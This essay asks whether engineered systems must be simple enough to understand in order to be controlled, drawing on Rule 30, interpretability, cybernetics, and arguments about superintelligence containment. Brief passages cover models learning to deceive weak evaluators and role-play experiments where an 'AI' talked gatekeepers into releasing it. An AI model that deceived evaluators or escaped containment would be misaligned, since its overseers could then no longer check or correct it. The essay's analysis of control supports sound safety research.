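# Must an engineered system be simple enough to understand fully in order to be controlled?

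## The claim, and what understanding and control mean

Engineers have usually built machines whose behaviour they can foresee. A bridge designer calculates what load the bridge will bear before construction begins, and a programmer expects to know what a program will do before a customer runs it. Some writers conclude from this practice that people can control a system only if it is simple enough for them to understand fully. This is the necessity claim. If it is true, control and capability conflict wherever capability depends on complexity. If it is false, something less than full understanding is at least sometimes enough, and the remaining questions are what that is and who must have it.

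The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gave the engineering argument behind the claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Engineers start with the behaviour they want and try to design a system that will produce it. To do this reliably, they have to keep to systems whose behaviour they can readily understand and predict, because otherwise "we cannot be sure that the system will do what we want". Nature has no such constraint, so complicated behaviour is common in natural systems and rare in machines. It tends to surprise people whose intuitions come from building things.

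Later in the book, Wolfram attributes the constraint to the methods of traditional engineering rather than to a law about all possible technology. He thinks traditional engineering has considered only a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the possible systems, and he expects much new technology to come from the rest. He also sees no reason why an artifact with a simple purpose should look simple. His argument explains why engineers have preferred systems whose behavior they can foresee, while the necessity claim is stronger because it implies that they had no choice.

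### A simple rule with complicated behaviour

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that fixes the colours of the next row. In Rule 30 the colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and on that cell's left and right neighbours. The whole rule fits on one line, as Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes it in logical notation:

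new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Black counts as 1 and white as 0. OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. If the first row is a single black cell on a white background, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and a person can work out further rows by hand.

The pattern does not settle into anything simple. Wolfram saw diagonal bands on the left and scattered white triangles elsewhere, but in the column directly below the first black cell he found no repetition in a million steps. By the time of *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) he had a billion steps, still without repetition, and the colours had come out almost even: 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. Does it ever start to repeat? Do the two colours occur equally often in the long run?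 And is there a shortcut to the nth cell? Running the rule as far as row n takes a number of cell updates that grows as n², and nobody has proved whether some cleverer method could find the cell in fewer than about n steps. (Wolfram's name for behaviour that no shortcut can foretell is computational irreducibility.)

Forty years of work have produced partial answers. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey proved that no column settles permanently on one colour. Each diagonal of the pattern eventually repeats, but Nersissian (2026) proved in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* that there is no upper limit on how long the diagonals' periods can be. No one yet knows whether the centre column ever repeats.

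Our ability to predict Rule 30 is thus uneven. In 2002 Wolfram wrote that although one may be unable to predict the colour at a given step, one still knows that black and white will on average occur equally often. "Knows" was too strong for the single-cell start. The billion-step count is good evidence, but there was no proof, and Wolfram later offered a prize for one. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if a fair coin toss sets each cell in the first row, every later cell is black with probability one half. In Rule 110, another automaton of the same form, localised structures collide in ways that make even the averages very hard to predict.

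Anyone who demands simplicity for the sake of control therefore has to say whether the rule, the structure or the behaviour must be simple. Rule 30 has a simple rule and a simple starting state but complicated behaviour, so a simple rule does not guarantee foreseeable behaviour. Wolfram observes that an ordinary computer's hardware executes a few tens of kinds of elementary instruction, but a program that does something complicated is usually long and complicated itself. Conversely, his earlier paper *Approaches to complexity engineering* (1986) describes natural systems with so many components that nobody can predict any one component in detail, although the system as a whole behaves in a definite way and barely responds when single components fail.

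### Three premises

The argument for the necessity claim has three steps:

1. Control requires foresight of what the system will do.
2. Foresight requires understanding the whole system.
3. People can understand a system whole only if it is simple.

Together, these three premises imply that people can control only simple systems. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true, and the argument would then fail.

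A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, and nobody needs to have predicted the cold spell. This is feedback: measuring what a system does and using the measurement to choose the next action on it. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that somebody did foresee that heaters warm rooms, but foreseeing the effect of one's own action is much less than foreseeing everything that will happen. The essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* accordingly states the premise in a modest form for artificial intelligence (AI): to give an AI system the right values, one must be able to predict *some* aspects of its behaviour. Some uses also depend on unforeseeable detail. Wolfram mentions cryptography, and for many years Rule 30 generated the random integers in his company's program Mathematica, according to the hobby site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

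Where control does need foresight, it may come from experience, for example, rather than from understanding the whole system. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), the philosophers Durán and Formanek defend a view they call computational reliabilism. As *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) summarizes it, a scientist may trust a procedure because it has produced mostly good results in a large number of applications, even if no one can understand how it works.

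Such trust is limited because a record covers only the tested conditions, meaning those in which someone has measured the system's behaviour. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that estimated patients' risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This was correct in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, they would have withheld from asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk. Further testing on the old records would not have exposed the fault, but someone who looked inside the model and knew some medicine might well have caught it.

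Whether only simple systems can be understood fully depends largely on what "fully" means. On the strictest reading, one person must hold every detail in mind at once. On a looser reading, a team can understand a system fully if each part has a member who understands it. Rule 30, a simple program whose behavior is hard to predict, does not refute the premise that only simple systems can be understood fully, because that premise makes simplicity necessary for understanding, not sufficient.

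### What there is to understand

In the claim that control requires full understanding, "full understanding" means knowing how a system works well enough to explain and predict all its relevant behaviour without just running it. By that standard, nobody fully understands the cellular automaton Rule 30. There are also several kinds of partial knowledge, and a person can have one without another.

Lipton, a computer scientist, was writing about interpretability, which is how far people can understand the inner workings of a model. A model here is a program that has learned from data to make predictions. His strictest notion is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton notes that an interpretable model in this sense is a simple one, and researchers still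 use the test to require simplicity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees, which are branching series of questions, to pass it. Large trees show that the notion is ambiguous, because a model's size is different from the work needed for one prediction. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions before each answer can have more than a million endpoints, so a person could check any single answer in twenty steps but could not survey the whole tree. By either measure, a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy set of rules.

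Understanding the parts is less demanding. It requires only that someone can put into words what each input, parameter and calculation means, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying on this too much, because a part's meaning can depend on the rest of the model. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

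Knowledge of the whole mechanism has layers. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), separates knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. Climate models show that having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having the others. A climate model may appear to follow a tidy high-level algorithm, but over the years its programmers add local fixes simply because they make the model work, and these fixes may change what the algorithm really is. Creel advises seeking whichever layer the task requires, rather than giving up on transparency because complete transparency is unattainable.

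One can also know a single property of a system's behaviour and very little about why it holds. In an extreme case from mathematics, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages and was unreadable, so mathematicians know that the theorem is true but cannot say why.

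Engineers use the same technique on machines. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. This kind of knowledge matters for control because a person who wants a system to stay within certain limits needs to know that it will, but doesn't need to know everything else about it.

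### Who has to understand

The people involved with a system know different things about it. Its designer may know the principles it works on but nothing about the place where it will run, while its operator may know only the place. The controller, meaning the person, device or program that acts on the system to keep it within chosen limits, may be neither of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck driver who did not design or build the brakes but can check them, use them and report them to maintenance when they stop working. A thermostat has only a reading, a setting and a rule for switching. Together with the manufacturer and the occupants, it keeps the room warm, though quite possibly none of the people involved could explain the entire arrangement.

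Opacity therefore depends partly on the observer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in distinguishing systems that are opaque to users who lack the training to examine them from systems that no human can understand, including their developers. A car may be a black box, a system known by its inputs and outputs rather than its inner workings, to its driver but not to a mechanic. If the designer's knowledge counts, a car meets the necessity claim's requirement of full understanding. A large neural network does not, because no one fully understands it. People do not meet the requirement either, since Lipton remarks that human beings are transparent in none of his senses. Yet in another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a delivery company gets its parcels delivered by setting constraints and incentives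 for drivers whose minds it cannot inspect.

### What counts as control

In the necessity claim, control means reliably keeping a system's behaviour or results within limits that someone has chosen and can change. The core of this definition comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, described a regulator (his word for a controller) as something that keeps essential variables within a desired set despite disturbances, which are anything that pushes the system away from the chosen limits. If an office should stay at 20 °C, give or take two degrees, the desired set is 18 to 22 °C, the disturbances include the weather and open windows, and control means keeping the temperature in that range despite them.

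Chin and colleagues prefer a broader definition, in which people are in control if they can choose goals that are realistic but would not come about anyway, and can reliably reach them. A goal is a set of desired states of the world, much like Ashby's permitted set, so the two definitions nearly agree on what it means to achieve one. But Ashby's regulator takes the permitted set as given, whereas Chin and colleagues require that someone can set the goal and later reset it. If the landlord locks the thermostat at 20 °C, the device still regulates the temperature, but tenants who would like 23 °C do not control it. The definition also excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery.

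Their wider definition shifts attention from the machine to the people, who might keep achieving their goals without directly controlling a particular machine. Evidence that people are in control in this sense is therefore not always evidence that they control the system in question. The narrower definition is usually better for testing the necessity claim, provided it also requires that someone be able to change the limits. Neither definition mentions understanding or simplicity. This matters because if control were defined as the ability to predict everything a system will do, the necessity claim would be true by definition and no experiment could test it.

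Control on either definition comes in degrees. It depends partly on reliability. Computer engineers may aim to keep equipment within its operating conditions 95 per cent of the time, and a target of 99 per cent would require more control over the same machine. It also depends on how narrow the limits are, since holding a room within a tenth of a degree is harder than holding it within two degrees. Finally, it depends on the range of disturbances the system can handle. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may lack the power for a blizzard, and a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless in any weather. Chin and colleagues treat both failures as shortages of what Ashby called requisite variety, the capacity to respond to whatever the surroundings do. They add that control is relative to a person and to a level. A company can lose control of one delivery route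 and keep control of its business, and an event that leaves one group in control may leave another helpless.

Full understanding might therefore be necessary to keep a system within very narrow limits under every possible disturbance, but not to keep it within wide limits under the usual ones. Wolfram's remarks about AI in the interview *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* concern the stricter kind of control. He argues that no prescriptive set of principles could constrain AI systems in every way people want, because irreducible computation will always produce some unexpected consequence. But a system can often surprise its operators and still never leave the limits they chose for it.

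## Arguments that capable systems are too complex to understand or control

While Wolfram argues from what engineers can foresee, other writers argue that whatever makes a system fast, intelligent or adaptable also makes it harder to understand, predict or steer. Several of their arguments support something weaker than the necessity claim.

### Machines faster than their operators

Speed was the concern of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* gave that field its name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) he accepted that people may be able to comprehend any machine they make, sooner or later. But "later" could mean long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He concluded that our understanding of machines must develop "pari passu", or at an equal pace, with their performance. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

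1. To prevent a harmful result, people must step in before the machine has produced it.
2. To step in at the right moment, they must understand what the machine is doing while it is doing it.
3. Some machines act faster than people can understand them.

People can therefore lose control of a machine that they could have understood, given time. Complexity makes this worse by lengthening the time they need, but the argument doesn't depend on complexity. For example, a driver who understands a car perfectly may still see a wall too late to brake.

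However, Wiener's own examples do not support so strong a demand for understanding. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner lacked a count of unsold bottles, and knowing the machinery better would not have helped him. Wiener compares this kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he does not feel the position of his body. The controller needs timely information that bears on the next action, which may be much less than an understanding of the machine.

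The controller also does not have to be a person. A fuse breaks an electrical circuit long before a person could notice the fault, and it works the same way whichever appliance has failed. Speed prevents this kind of control only if nobody can build a device that detects a fault quickly enough, or if nobody can say beforehand what the fault will look like.

Wiener's example of a machine that learns was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed its past games, adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought that such machines had escaped their maker's "completely effective control". They were still under control in the sense that they could be kept within chosen limits. The program made moves that nobody foresaw, but they were all legal, and its programmer, Arthur Samuel, could stop it or change it. Samuel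 did not share Wiener's alarm. In comments on Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called the later worry about automation an "obsession".

A learning machine that decides when to launch missiles would be more dangerous. It would have to learn from war games because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. Wiener feared that it might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted. For actions too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, he advised people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired. Such control has to be exercised in advance, and it requires people to know what they want and whether the machine will pursue it. A simple machine, such as the bottle factory, can fail this test as badly as a complex one.

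Wiener also makes an argument about slavery that does put capability and control in direct conflict. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but no slave can be completely both, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman owner. The argument depends on the slave having wishes of his own, not on whether the owner understood him, so it applies to machines only to the extent that they pursue purposes other than the ones people gave them.

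### Too simple to be intelligent

In *The Third Law* (2019), the historian of technology George Dyson proposes that any system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently. His law can be written as an argument: intelligent behaviour requires a complicated system, and nobody can understand a system that complicated, so nobody can understand an intelligent system.

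Dyson's law supports a conclusion about control only with the added premise that people cannot control what they do not understand. That premise is more or less the necessity claim itself, so Dyson's law cannot be a reason to believe that claim. If both were true, however, nobody could control any intelligent system.

Dyson does little to establish the law. He presents it after a law of Ashby's, which he misstates, and one he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a complex system is its own simplest description. Dyson has turned von Neumann's conjecture about the visual cortex into a law about all complex systems. In a passage quoted in *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003), von Neumann said only that it was "not at all certain" that a real object might not be the simplest description of itself "in this domain".

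It is also doubtful that intelligent behaviour always requires a complicated mechanism. A program that followed every possible line of play to the end would play perfect chess, and its code would fit on a page or so. There are far too many lines to search in practice, so real chess programs use shortcuts, which make them more complicated. The short program is easy to understand, but nobody can foresee its moves without doing the search. Dyson's law is more plausible if "understand" means foreseeing behaviour rather than knowing the mechanism, and if the machine has to answer within a reasonable time.

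Dyson himself points out that the law has a loophole, because people can build something without understanding it. He takes this as a warning. He thinks provably "good" AI is a myth and that our relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof". This overlooks that trust can rest on a long record of good results, and that single properties can be formally verified.

One of Dyson's examples even counts against the necessity claim. Suppose a company gives drivers a live traffic map in exchange for reports of their speed and location. The map soon begins steering the traffic, with no control room and no model of the traffic apart from the system itself. So a system can regulate something that nobody understands as a whole. Dyson reasonably worries that no one seems to be in charge. If nobody has chosen where the traffic should go, or could change it, nobody controls it,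 even if it flows smoothly.

### Specifying a system or letting it organise itself

If people can build systems they do not understand, they presumably give something up by doing so. Michael Conrad, a computer scientist who worked on computing with molecules, tried to identify this tradeoff in the 1980s, most directly in a chapter called "The Price of Programmability" (1988). Conrad and Zauner later wrote that a computing system cannot combine high programmability with high efficiency and a high capacity to evolve. They call a system programmable if someone can explicitly set its starting state and rules using a finite user manual that states how the components behave.

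The loss of efficiency is calculated by counting interactions. In a system of *n* particles, each might interact with every other, so about *n*² interactions could contribute to a computation. In a programmable system, each component can have only a fixed number of inputs, *C*, because the manual must remain correct as the designer adds components. That leaves *Cn* interactions, or a fraction *C*/*n* of the total. If *C* is 10, a system of a thousand particles can use 1 per cent of its possible interactions, and a system of a million can use 0.001 per cent. The calculation counts the interactions a programmer must exclude or ignore, without estimating how many of them would have been useful.

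The loss of evolvability has a different cause. A short program may determine a huge table of inputs and outputs, so changing one bit of the program usually changes many entries in the table. This makes it hard to improve the program in small steps, as evolution would.

Conrad and Zauner also calculate how much a programmer might have to specify to sort images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels into two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, and a list with one bit for each would fill more than 10²⁰ gigabytes. Most ways to sort them have no description much shorter than that list, so nobody could program them. But Conrad and Zauner concede that adaptation, such as training, takes time and may reach no more functions than programming does. They claim only that the functions it reaches can be more complex. The tasks people care about may also be among the rare ones with short descriptions.

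*DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 1998) proposes a design that clearly shows how this trade-off affects control. In most DNA computing, chemists avoid effects of the molecule's folding so that simple pairing rules predict what will happen in the test tube. Conrad and Zauner wanted to exploit those effects. Input signals would determine the chemical form of the strands that attach to a backbone, and the shape of the resulting molecule would classify the input. No one could write rules for the folding, but experimenters could vary the sequences, the surrounding solution and the threshold for reading the result, and keep whatever classified well. They would then control the result, at least for the inputs they had tested, without controlling the steps that produced it.

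Programmability does not guarantee that a system does what its designer wants. Langdon's bibliographic notes on the 1988 chapter include Conrad's remark that large programs will inevitably be incorrect "in some measure". A machine can also be programmable at one level and not at another. Conrad and Zauner mention artificial neural networks, whose simple components follow fixed rules but which lose effective programmability as they organise themselves. When such a network runs on an ordinary chip, engineers have specified the chip in detail, but training has shaped the network.

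Complexity engineers accept this loss and try to specify as little as possible. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, describes a system with *N* variables. The engineer constrains *N*c of them and leaves the remaining *N*u to the system's own dynamics. The engineer constrains every variable in a fully engineered system and none in a fully self-organised one. Complexity engineers want *N*u to be much larger than *N*c, and they choose the few constraints so that the system settles into useful behaviour and avoids useless states.

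Ganesh's example is reservoir computing. An input signal enters a large network with fixed internal connections (the reservoir), and engineers train only the layer that reads the output. With 1,000 units, the reservoir may have a million internal connections, but a single output needs only 1,000 trained weights. Engineers don't have to choose each internal connection for a purpose, but they do have to make sure that the effect of old inputs on the network fades. A common way to ensure this is to keep the spectral radius of the connection matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) below one, and countless different sets of connections satisfy that condition. The engineer therefore knows one fact about the whole network and very little about what any particular connection contributes. Ganesh thinks that traditional methods remain much better for ordinary digital chips.

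Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, argues that it makes sense to engineer self-organising systems only if we can predict how unpredictable they will be. He thinks we can often foresee what kinds of event will occur but not when or where, much as forecasters can describe tomorrow's weather and the general character of a season but are bad at predicting the weather in between. Since no formal method can derive the local rules that would produce a desired overall behaviour, Fromm recommends the scientific method, in which engineers form a hypothesis about the system, test it in simulation, and revise the design.

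Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, restate the trade-off between controllability and adaptability as a matter of degree. They begin with an invented but plausible case in which a swarm of drones meets a fallen tree. Under the strictest rules, all the drones swerve together, start to oscillate and fail to cover their area. With about 40 per cent less constraint, they scatter briefly and recover within three seconds. The paper defines controllability as the probability that a system stays within its target range for a whole run. In its model, controllability rises with the strength of constraint λ as 1 − e^(−αλ), while adaptability falls as e^(−γλ), where α and γ are positive constants. Raising controllability from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore takes 50 per cent more constraint, and no finite amount achieves 100 per cent. The paper advises designers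 to stay close to the least constraint that meets the requirement.

This proposal so far has no evidence behind it. Li and colleagues ran only small pilot simulations, which they do not count as a test. Their formulas also fit their hypotheses badly. They expect a little constraint to improve adaptability, but in the model adaptability falls as soon as constraint is added. Still, the model does not include understanding. A designer could find the right amount of constraint by trial and error, and too much would make the system less adaptable whether or not anyone understood it.

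### Predicting a stronger mind

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues from intelligence rather than complexity. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
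4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so no person can make such predictions.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions. A novice can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play like one. The proof also does not cover people with tools. Someone with a copy of the program and its inputs might learn its next decision by running the copy. One can answer that the copy is then making the prediction, but in that case the proof limits only what unaided people can predict. Yampolskiy accepts the narrower reading, saying that we cannot predict specific actions "precisely and consistently" but that forecasts better than chance remain possible.

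A system can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy notes that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. The cellular automaton Rule 30 surprises people even though it has no intelligence.

Yampolskiy himself discusses a reply to the argument, based on chess. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would choose, but they did know that it would try to win. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less confident about its next move and more confident that it will win. Yampolskiy quotes a name for this, "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Both effects occur because the stronger player's moves are better than the ones the observer would have found.

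Predicting a system's result is enough to control it only if three conditions hold. First, someone must have been able to choose the result. Kasparov might have become quite sure that he would lose to Deep Blue, but this would have given him no control over it. Second, the result must be the one people want. The bottle factory would go bankrupt if it made as many bottles as possible, even if everyone had confidently predicted that it would. Third, the steps must be harmless, or something must keep them within bounds, as the rules of chess do by allowing only moves that cause no damage off the board. Outside games, Yampolskiy writes, there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and the great majority of them are unsafe. A passenger who asks a driver to reach the airport as fast as possible may correctly predict an early arrival and still object to the driver running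 red lights.

But people can limit the steps without predicting them. A speed limiter on the car works on every route, including routes nobody thought of. Some dissenters whom Yampolskiy cites make a similar point about superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks we can at least exclude some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents. A controller often needs to exclude an outcome, which requires less knowledge than predicting the exact action.

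Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but, because it is unpredictable, never completely safe. The claim that complete safety is impossible needs an extra premise, that a system is completely safe only if someone can predict each of its actions. A chess program that can output only legal moves is a small-scale counterexample, because it is safe even when nobody can predict its moves. The proof does not settle the much harder question of whether anyone can set such limits on a system that acts in the wider world and may find ways around them that its designers missed.

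### Systems that adapt to their controllers

Another argument is that neural networks, like markets and ecosystems, are complex adaptive systems, with many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Simple attempts to control such systems often have unwanted effects. A highway built to relieve congestion can attract more drivers and make the congestion worse, and a predator introduced to reduce an invasive species can eat native species too. If deep neural networks are the same kind of system, we should expect attempts to control them to have unwanted effects too.

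Familiar engineering remedies may not help much. Redundancy, for instance, normally makes a machine safer because a spare part takes over when another fails. But neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so removing or altering one copy may leave the others working.

How far the analogy holds is debatable. Unlike drivers, who have aims and choose new routes when conditions change, artificial neurons have no aims, and their connections change only during training. But a deployed model has users, some of whom look for ways around its safeguards, so the model and its users together may well behave as an adaptive system even if the model alone does not. The remedies that follow from the analogy are also forms of control. One is to begin training with careful evaluators rather than error-prone ones, because a model that has learned to fool poor evaluators might get better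 at deception as the evaluators improve. Another is to train models to have limited aims, and a third is not to build some systems at all. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that control is harder than it looks, but not that it is impossible.

Critics have called the argument circular. If "complex" partly means "hard to understand", and people must understand a system to control it, then complex systems are hard to control almost by definition. This objection holds for that definition, but not if "complex" means having many interacting and adapting parts, because one can then count the parts, observe whether they adapt, and separately find out how well people control the system.

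A better objection is that the examples mostly describe single attempts. A city whose new highway fills with traffic can try a toll next. Over many attempts, a controller who gets feedback may do well with a system even if the first plan failed. But the controller has to notice the failures and survive them, and a failure with Wiener's missile launcher would not be survivable. The controller also has to learn faster than the system adapts. Each weak course of antibiotics kills the most vulnerable bacteria and spares the resistant ones, so later courses can be less likely to work.

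Efforts to control complex systems have a better record than the examples of failure suggest. Jason Crawford's *How to tame a complex system*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, describes several that worked. People cannot control the weather, but they irrigate fields, heat buildings and get enough warning of a hurricane to evacuate a city. Oil refiners do not know the exact composition of the next crude oil to be extracted, but their processes turn it into a consistent product. Crawford concludes that a system need not be perfectly predictable to be controllable, so long as its variability is known.

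In many of these cases, people control what the system does to them without changing the system itself. This gives them only partial control of its results. For example, a levee might be exactly as high as the 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood that high is about 26 per cent, provided that rivers continue to behave as they have in the records.

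Infectious disease is the hardest of Crawford's cases because germs evolve in response to what people do, but sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have still reduced deaths from infection by orders of magnitude. These measures worked because a very complicated system has some simple features. Almost all germs reach people by a few routes, such as food, water, air and insect bites, and enough heat kills almost all of them. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another, so doctors have needed new drugs. But surgeons still sterilise their scalpels with heat, without needing to know which species are on them.

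## Proofs about predicting what a program will do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict what every program will do. Someone who cannot foresee how a complicated program will behave therefore cannot always rely on a second program to predict it. Turing's example was the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

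The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H always answers this question correctly. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly.

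In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs compute. By Rice's theorem, any property of a program's results is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. For instance, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

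### A perfect safety checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They asked whether a checker could decide, for every program and every input, if running the program would harm people. Their argument uses a program with two lines:

run program P on input I
do something harmful

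The first line is harmless because P runs without access to the outside world. The rest of the argument is as follows:

1. If P stops on input I, the program goes on to the second line and does harm.
2. If P runs for ever, the program never reaches the second line and does no harm.
3. A perfect safety checker would therefore reveal, by its verdict on the two-line program, whether P stops.
4. No program can tell this for every P and I, so no perfect safety checker exists.

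This proof is sound, and it does not depend on P being large or intelligent. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. Checking the machine would then involve checking arbitrary programs, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it act whenever it would not. Their theorem shows that no checker can always do both, but it leaves open a checker that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones too. A checker that blocked everything would meet that description but be useless, while a better one would pass only the programs it could prove harmless. They accept that approximate checking is possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero, but they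 do not mention that all the errors could be false alarms.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk soon pointed out, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

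CSER also questions the assumption about running arbitrary programs, since engineers could build an AI that does not do so. This may be a costly restriction, because writing and running new programs is a large part of what makes some AI systems useful. But it may also be unnecessary. A computer can be able to run any program and still have no output except a single lamp, and nobody needs to analyse its programs to know that it can only switch the lamp on or off. What matters is which actions the results of a program can lead to. (People who watch the lamp may of course do something foolish because of it.)

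More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. It bases this on Turing's theorem and on Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. The same distinction applies here. An ordinary laptop is expressive in this sense because it can run any program, given enough memory. Some questions about what laptops will do are therefore undecidable in general, but a laptop running a calculator program is still predictable.

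An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now shows how much people can settle without a general procedure. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. The busy beaver problem asks, in one version, how long a machine with *n* internal states can run on a blank tape before it stops. No program can answer this for every *n*. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gave a computer-checked proof that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps, after deciding for each of 181,385,789 machines whether it stops.

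The busy beaver problem also shows that small programs can be hard to predict. The six-state record holder that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10^36,534 steps. They note that any method for deciding the problem must grow more complicated without limit as *n* grows. The particular program an engineer has to predict may therefore be one of the hard ones, even if it is short.

### What a program computes and how it does so

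Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the theorem covers what a machine computes but not how. Intelligence probably depends on both. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if it gave the same answers as a fast one.

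Containment may also depend on both a program's output and how it runs. Fox imagines two programs that always give the same output, but one writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Anyone who can watch the memory can learn the secret, so only the other program is properly contained. Rice's theorem covers only properties that programs with the same input-output behavior share, so it does not apply to containment in this sense.

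The objection is correct, but it does not affect the proof that uses the two-line program, because that proof relies on the halting problem rather than Rice's theorem. A property can also be undecidable even if Rice's theorem does not cover it. Fox proves this for one such property, having a given number of states and stopping on every input. He still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because in role-playing experiments a person playing an AI has talked human gatekeepers into releasing the AI. These experiments are evidence that containment is difficult in practice, not that it is undecidable.

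Fox's attention to time is more useful for control. Whether a program will ever do something unsafe is undecidable, but one can find out whether it will do so within its first million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps.

### Processes with no shortcut

Running a program is a poor way to predict what it will do if the result comes no sooner than the event. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after *n* steps with substantially less work than going through the steps. Rule 30 is a candidate.

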